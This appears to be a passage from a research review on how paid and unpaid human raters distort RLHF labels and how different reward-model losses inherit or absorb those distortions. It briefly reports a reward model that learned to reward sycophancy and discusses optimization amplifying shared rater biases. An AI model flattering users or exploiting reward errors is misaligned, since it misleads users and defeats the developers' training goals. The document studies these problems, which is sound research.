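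A developer could add test questions using outputs that several specialists had independently graded 3, and accept neighboring grades as correct. That would give raters a reason to consider the middle grades carefully, but careful raters would fail these questions more often. The Prolific experiment can't show how large the problem is, because its seven other questions also had fairly clear answers.

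*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, compares two ways to check raters when there is no right answer. One matches a rater's labels against an expert's, and the other checks whether the rater's own labels are consistent. The paper's model assumes that a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random.

Comparing raters with experts works poorly when careful people disagree. If 70% of people prefer response A, a careful rater and a careful expert agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time, so the developer needs many comparisons to tell the two raters apart. A careful rater who sees the same pair again is more likely to repeat their own choice than to match an expert's. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favored the same response 68% of the time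 after three days. At that rate, the developer would need about a fifth as many repeated pairs as comparisons with an expert.

Repeated questions can also check raters on close calls, unlike hidden questions whose answers are certain. But they reward any stable habit, including always choosing the longer response or always choosing the worse one on purpose. *How Humans Help LLMs* covers only choices between two responses and leaves ordinal feedback to future work.

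The paper also proves that no payment scheme can in general make the company's loss shrink faster than 1/n, so payments that rise steadily with measured quality achieve the best possible rate. The loss shrinks more slowly under a pass-or-fail bonus because raters can adjust their effort by small amounts. If they could choose only between a few levels of effort, such as careful and careless, the loss under the bonus would fall exponentially.

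### Users who rate for free

Some feedback comes from unpaid users. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of responses to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. Because no vendor reviews them, they also have no reason to predict what a colleague would say. The developer can't use hidden test questions to check their answers, because users write their own prompts, and can't require them to judge the same pair again.

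Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Suppose careful users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ. A user with attentiveness η, from 0 for coin flipping to 1 for full attention, then chooses the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and one who chooses at random 50%. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's record of choices to estimate how attentive that person is. The developer keeps only the labels from users who seem attentive. In Cai and Li's numerical experiments, this filtering improved the alignment of the resulting models.

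A user's choices alone aren't enough to estimate both μ and η. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or mostly careless, with an η of 0.2, when μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs. The method also needs many choices from each user, because someone flipping a coin will pick the stronger model at least 12 times out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

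A harder problem is that a developer can mistake unusual taste for carelessness. A rater who reads every response and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will pick the stronger model less often than expected, and the developer may discard their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when the win rate differs between people. This would help if the developer can find the right groups, but developers who want to learn about minority preferences would have to be careful about whose labels they discard.

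### Low effort and deliberate misreporting

Of the motives in the earlier theories, paid jobs most clearly give raters reasons to save time and to satisfy the reviewer. There is better evidence that raters act on the first, though most of it is indirect. It includes the complaints about time limits, the dismissals for using AI and one contractor's admission. The Prolific data are also consistent with raters trying to save time. People who failed a test question that looked like an ordinary one were about as accurate on the other questions as if they had flipped a coin on about a quarter of them and answered the rest as well as those who passed. They may instead have misunderstood the task or found it harder.

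For the second motive, reviews and suspensions clearly reward agreement, but there is no good estimate of how often they lead raters to change a grade. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites noise of more than 20% in many preference datasets, but that figure doesn't provide an estimate because the noise can also come from carelessness, honest mistakes or real disagreement.

There is very little direct evidence that raters deliberately enter false judgments. The clearest account comes from another anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies and told Cox that they either chose at random or purposely picked the worst output, sometimes to sabotage training. The theory behind the median assumes instead that raters exaggerate a real opinion to move the result toward it. Other raters may share the contractor's motive, since 36% of the survey's respondents believed they were training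 AI to replace their own jobs, but they don't necessarily act on that belief.

The contractor doubted that their choices made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. But each person's choices matter more when only a few raters see each item, as in the NVIDIA collections. A saboteur also does more damage than a careless rater. Suppose 100 raters each choose the better of two responses 90% of the time. Replacing ten of them with people who choose at random lowers the share of correct labels to 86%, and so does replacing five with saboteurs who choose the better response 10% of the time.

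## How reward models inherit distorted ratings

The same cautious, exaggerated or careless label can do a lot of harm or almost none, depending on which loss function the developer uses to turn it into a training target.

### From labels to losses

Write r for the number that a reward model gives an output, called its reward. In regression, the model learns to predict the grade g, and the loss is the squared error:

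(r − g)².

Most other losses use pairs. Let Δ be the reward of the response that the rater preferred minus the reward of the other response. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater prefers the first response with probability σ(Δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The loss is

−log σ(Δ).

It uses the winner but not the strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three ways developers add this strength by hand. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let p be a probability the developer assigns to each label.

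| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) |
| Soft label | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) |

The margin loss keeps pushing two rewards apart until the gap is well above the margin m. The scaled loss counts a "much better" label three times. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for p = 0.95 and 1.10 for p = 0.75.

Ordinal regression, which Afsharrad and colleagues propose, estimates cut-offs between the labels along with the rewards. Let Δ now be the second response's reward minus the first's, so that higher labels go with larger gaps. If ζ(k) is the cut-off just above label k, the model assumes that

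P(label is k or lower) = σ(ζ(k) − Δ).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the rater gave. This resembles the rater-threshold models in the earlier section, except that all raters share one set of cut-offs.

### When every rater compresses the scale

Suppose that all raters on a seven-point scale squeeze their grades into the range from 3 to 5.

| Grade deserved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
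|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade entered | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Regression passes this straight on to the rewards. The gap between the best and worst outputs shrinks from 6 to 2.

A developer who uses the grades only to pick a winner loses much less information. Of the 21 possible pairs of different grades, five now produce a tie and the other 16 keep the same winner. The ties are between close grades, so the reward model gets fewer examples of fine distinctions, but it isn't trained on any false ones.

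Bradley-Terry training may lose nothing when raters understate their preferences, if they compare outputs directly and can't record a tie. This is true of the NVIDIA rule when three people label a pair. If they disagree about which response is better, their ratings either span more than two points or average to about zero, so the researchers drop the pair. If they agree, the researchers keep it, because ratings for the same response range from 1 to 3 and so differ by at most two points. Raters who turn every "much better" into "slightly better" therefore don't change which pairs the researchers keep or which response wins.

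They do change the three losses that use strength. Under the margin loss, the gradient on a pair falls to a tenth of its maximum when the reward gap reaches m + 2.2, so reducing m from 3 to 1 lowers that point from 5.2 to 3.2. Under the scaled loss, the pair has a third of the weight it had before. With the soft labels above, the target gap falls from 2.94 to 1.10.

Ordinal regression can adjust when raters shift toward milder labels. If raters used to say "much better" for gaps above 4 and now say it only for gaps above 6, the model can keep the same rewards and move the cut-off to 6. This works only while raters still use several labels.

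The adjustment may also be incomplete. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a reward model fits every training label, multiplying all rewards and cut-offs by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Training would then increase the rewards and cut-offs without limit, so the researchers add a penalty for large cut-offs. That penalty also discourages the wider cut-offs that compressed labels require.

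### Why the size of a reward matters

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best possible model under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r/β).

The formula uses r only as r/β, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. With β = 1, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better output by 7.4, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by 2.7. If the two outputs were equally likely at first, the better one ends up with a probability of 88% in the first case and 73% in the second, so a model trained on compressed grades learns less from its raters.

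If raters compress the whole scale evenly, a developer can correct for it by lowering β, and may do so unknowingly by trying several values and keeping the best result. But real raters often compress one end of the scale more than the other. Suppose a poor, a good and an excellent output deserve rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and start out equally likely, but raters who avoid the top grade reduce the excellent output's reward to 1.5.

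| | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved rewards, β = 1 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| Top compressed, β = 1 | 12.2% | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Top compressed, β = 0.5 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Halving β restores the odds between the excellent and the poor output, but the good one still appears more than twice as often as it should, so no single β corrects both errors.

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on these sizes. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order. This is correct for best-of-n selection, in which the developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 lead to the same choice as 0, 1 and 3. But the sizes still matter when the developer uses the rewards to train the language model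 with a fixed β.

### When raters compress differently

Compression can reverse the order of two responses if only some raters do it. Suppose rater A uses the compressed scale above and rater B follows the guidelines. Rater A gives a 5 to a response that deserves a 7. Rater B gives a second response to the same prompt the 6 it deserves. The worse response now has the higher grade, although both raters judged quality correctly.

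| | Output worth 7 | Output worth 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grades both | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| B grades both | 7 | 6 | Correct order |
| A grades the first, B the second | 5 | 6 | Reversed |
| B grades the first, A the second | 7 | 5 | Correct order, gap doubled |

If one rater grades both outputs and never gives a better output a lower grade, that rater's habits can create a tie or change the size of the gap between the grades, but they cannot reverse the order. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each rater graded both responses to a prompt before comparing them, which gives this protection.

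A regression model also compares grades across prompts, which mixes strict and lenient raters. If a strict rater lowers the grades of all responses to one prompt by the same amount, the shift is harmless, because the formula for the best model compares outputs only within a prompt and the shift cancels. It doesn't cancel if strict or lenient raters mostly grade one kind of output. For example, if one vendor's lenient raters grade mainly long responses, a reward model could learn to favor length.

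*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured how much raters differ in this way, using PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries graded AI responses from 0 to 100. Raj fitted an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 raters to convert the reward model's output into that person's grades, and pulled estimates based on few ratings toward the average. This reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's grades from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Correcting only the offsets gave most of the improvement, reducing the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. These raters therefore differed mostly in how high they graded, and less in how widely they spread their grades.

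That is reassuring for developers who have one person judge both outputs, because an offset cancels in the comparison. Raj also proves that the correction can't change which output a reward model prefers if every slope is positive. In the data, accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without the correction. On MultiPref, a collection of ordinal preference labels, the correction reduced the error by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula predicted 18%. Raj attributes the failure to the method's statistical assumptions, which suit continuous grades better than ordinal labels.

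### When a minority exaggerates

The effect of exaggeration also depends heavily on the loss. Suppose ten raters judge two outputs on the seven-point scale. Eight find the first slightly better and would grade the pair 5 and 4. Two find the second slightly better and would grade it 4 and 5. If those two instead enter 1 and 7, or call the second "much better" in a direct comparison, the reward gap that minimizes the loss changes as follows, where a positive gap favors the first output.

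| Loss | All honest | Minority exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on grades | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| Margin | +2.15 | +2.11 |
| Scaled | +1.39 | +0.29 |
| Soft label | +0.62 | +0.45 |
| Ordinal regression | +0.47 | +0.19 |

The gaps are on different scales, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The soft-label row uses a p of 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better". The last row assumes six labels with fixed cut-offs at −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3.

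Of the losses compared here, only regression gives the minority the result it wants. With grades this close, the minority must exceed one in seven raters under regression and one in four under the scaled loss. Under the margin loss, the push from a single label can never exceed 1, so a rater who has already voted against the first output can gain little more influence by reporting a larger margin.

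This limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating the strength of a preference, but not how much they can gain by misreporting winners across many pairs, which is the kind of misreporting studied in work on strategyproof RLHF. With three labels under the NVIDIA rule, one dissenter can also get a pair dropped by entering −1 when the other two favor the second response, and exaggerating to −3 would have no further effect.

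### Ratings against rankings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made an early comparison of grades and rankings in *Peering Through Preferences*. They paid 26 workers on Mechanical Turk, half to grade responses from 1 to 7 and half to compare the same responses in pairs. Four workers judged each item. The order implied by the grades differed from the direct comparison for about 59% of 500 pairs.

Most of the differences behind that figure involve a tie, so it is less serious than it sounds. Grades and comparisons favored opposite responses in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Different people also did the grading and the comparing, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary disagreement between raters.

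Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and used them to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. Human judges compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The chosen responses won 45.1% of the time with the ranking-based reward model and 39.2% with the grade-based one, compared with 33.9% for responses picked at random. But the advantage of rankings disappeared when the judges graded each response separately. Also, the reward models were trained on GPT-3.5's labels because there were too few human ones, so the experiment doesn't show what reward models inherit from human raters.

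Wang and colleagues later made a better comparison with human labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. The same raters gave both grades and preference-strength labels, and the labels correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness grades. Even so, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness grade, so comparisons can recover differences that are lost when raters round to a grade.

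The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model with each loss and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness grades | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 |

Grades and comparisons did about equally well when training used the strength of the preference, and combining them did best. If raters compressed their ratings so much that they entered "slightly better" for every winner, the scaled loss would become the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and, judging by the table, the score would fall by roughly 1.2 points. However, RewardBench checks only which of two rewards is higher, so it can't detect rewards that are all too small.

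### Learned cut-offs on human labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal regression on the human labels of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They trained three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on each dataset, and scored them on RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench. This gives 12 comparisons between ordinal regression and the three losses with hand-set numbers.

The best ordinal version forces the cut-offs for the two responses to mirror each other. It beat all three hand-set losses in seven of the 12 comparisons. Compared with the best of the three each time, it ranged from 4.1 points better to 3.9 points worse. Each setup used a single random seed, so chance may explain much of this variation. The results support using learned cut-offs by default, since developers then don't have to choose margins, but they don't show a consistent gain in accuracy.

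The model that learned its cut-offs during training was much better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 new pairs, this ordinal model's predicted label was within one level of the human label 72.5% of the time. Among models trained with the older losses and given cut-offs afterwards, the best was that close 48.7% of the time. A developer who wants to know how much better an output is should therefore estimate the cut-offs during training.

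The ordinal model also made fewer errors on RewardBench than a plain Bradley-Terry model (282 versus 433). When it preferred the wrong response, the average reward gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. Afsharrad and colleagues present the smaller gap as a sign of better calibration, but part of it may only reflect smaller rewards overall, since halving every reward would halve the gap without correcting any errors.

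One of their tests shows that small random errors in strength do little damage, but it doesn't show what happens when raters compress the scale, let alone when only some of them do. They moved training labels one level up or down, and accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% even when they moved every label, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. It fell to 75.7% when they replaced half of the labels with random ones. They call the one-level moves systematic noise and conclude that the cut-offs absorb it. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the noise had no consistent direction for a cut-off to adjust to. A one-level move also can't turn a winner into a loser, since a 1 becomes either a tie or a 2.

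### Scores that bunch together

Developers increasingly use AI judges, language models that grade outputs from a written prompt, and these often bunch their scores too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the scores clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, one judge scored the preferred response in a pair strictly higher 50.1% of the time, and another only 16.9%. In *MAGIC* (2025), AI essay graders gave scores near the average, while human graders used the full range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier reports of AI judges avoiding extreme grades. Most of the six video reward models in *RewardVerse* (2026) gave scores that fell in a narrow range or were shifted relative to human ratings.

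A reward model that minimizes squared error would bunch its scores even if every rater used the whole scale, because it predicts the average grade for outputs like the one it sees, and averages vary less than individual grades. If its best predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with human grades, they should have only half the spread. This is a simpler explanation than that the models learned caution from cautious raters, which none of the results above shows.

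The same effect appears when researchers use one human rater's grades to predict another's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied essays graded by two people. When one person's grade was a level higher, the other's was only half a level higher on average, although neither was more cautious than the other. The effect seems stronger in the AI judges. People put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, but none of five judges based on Jev, a model that returns scores without an explanation, put more than 9.3% of its scores there for any quality graded.

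Bunching also varies by task. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) compared Jev's scores with average human ratings. Jev's scores were 0.58 times as spread out as the human ratings for humor, but 1.10 times as spread out for summary relevance. Changing the number of levels on the scale shifted Jev's scores by up to 7.6% of the range but mostly preserved their order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Using such a judge to rank outputs is therefore safer than using it to accept every output above a fixed score.

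A model can match one group of raters but not another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with three experts and five crowdworkers who had graded the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, but the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Reward models trained on the two groups would learn different standards, and checking for consistency within each group would not reveal the difference.

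Disagreement between individual raters causes a related problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. The scores of reward models and AI judges followed the average human rating less closely when raters disagreed or when the responses were of similar quality. Any imperfect model would show some of this drop, because nearly equal responses leave little variation to predict, and even an average of 25 ratings is less certain when raters disagree. The study shows that model scores are least trustworthy on contested outputs, but it didn't trace this to the ratings the reward models learned from.

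The evidence of inheritance is clearer for AI labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between responses according to Claude's constitution, a document that explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy. A bias that human raters share can probably pass into a reward model too, but this experiment didn't include human labels.

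### Washing out or growing

Some of these distortions shrink as the number of labels grows, because independent errors cancel out. The averaging described earlier relies on this assumption. One-level errors in strength hardly affected Afsharrad and colleagues' models, and Wang and colleagues found that grades and comparisons led to similar accuracy.

The opposing view is that optimization exploits whatever errors remain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort labels, and that the distortion may persist through reward modeling and further training. The paper offers a way to audit for this but does not show that it happens.

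A simple calculation shows how both views can be right. Suppose the reward is an output's quality plus an error, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 64 outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. With no error, its quality would be 2.34 standard deviations above average. If raters' independent mistakes have averaged out to an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, its quality is still 2.33 above average. But suppose the error instead comes from a shared taste for a confident tone, and confidence varies as much as quality and is unrelated to it. The chosen output is then only 1.66 above average in quality, and also 1.66 above average in confidence. More labels from raters with the same taste wouldn't correct this bias.

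Training the model can amplify a shared taste much further. In their most successful run, Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.01. At that value, the formula for the best possible model turns a reward difference of 0.05 into a 148-fold change in the odds, though real training stops long before that point. The run raised the model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 55.7 to 85.0, so the reward model was clearly rewarding something useful. It also lengthened the average response from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, and nobody established how much of that increase came from raters' tastes.

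Raj reports that, in one test, training on an uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on a reward corrected for raters' offsets and slopes did not. This suggests that differences in how raters use the scale can matter under heavy optimization even when they don't affect accuracy on pairs. But the correction also changes the size of the rewards, so a different β might also have prevented the collapse.

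When raters avoid the top grade, the reward gap between a good and an excellent output shrinks, but the reward model's errors from rounding or too little training data don't. Those errors then more often determine which of the best outputs gets the higher reward, and optimization depends more on these comparisons as outputs improve. Lowering β restores the gap but enlarges the errors by the same factor.
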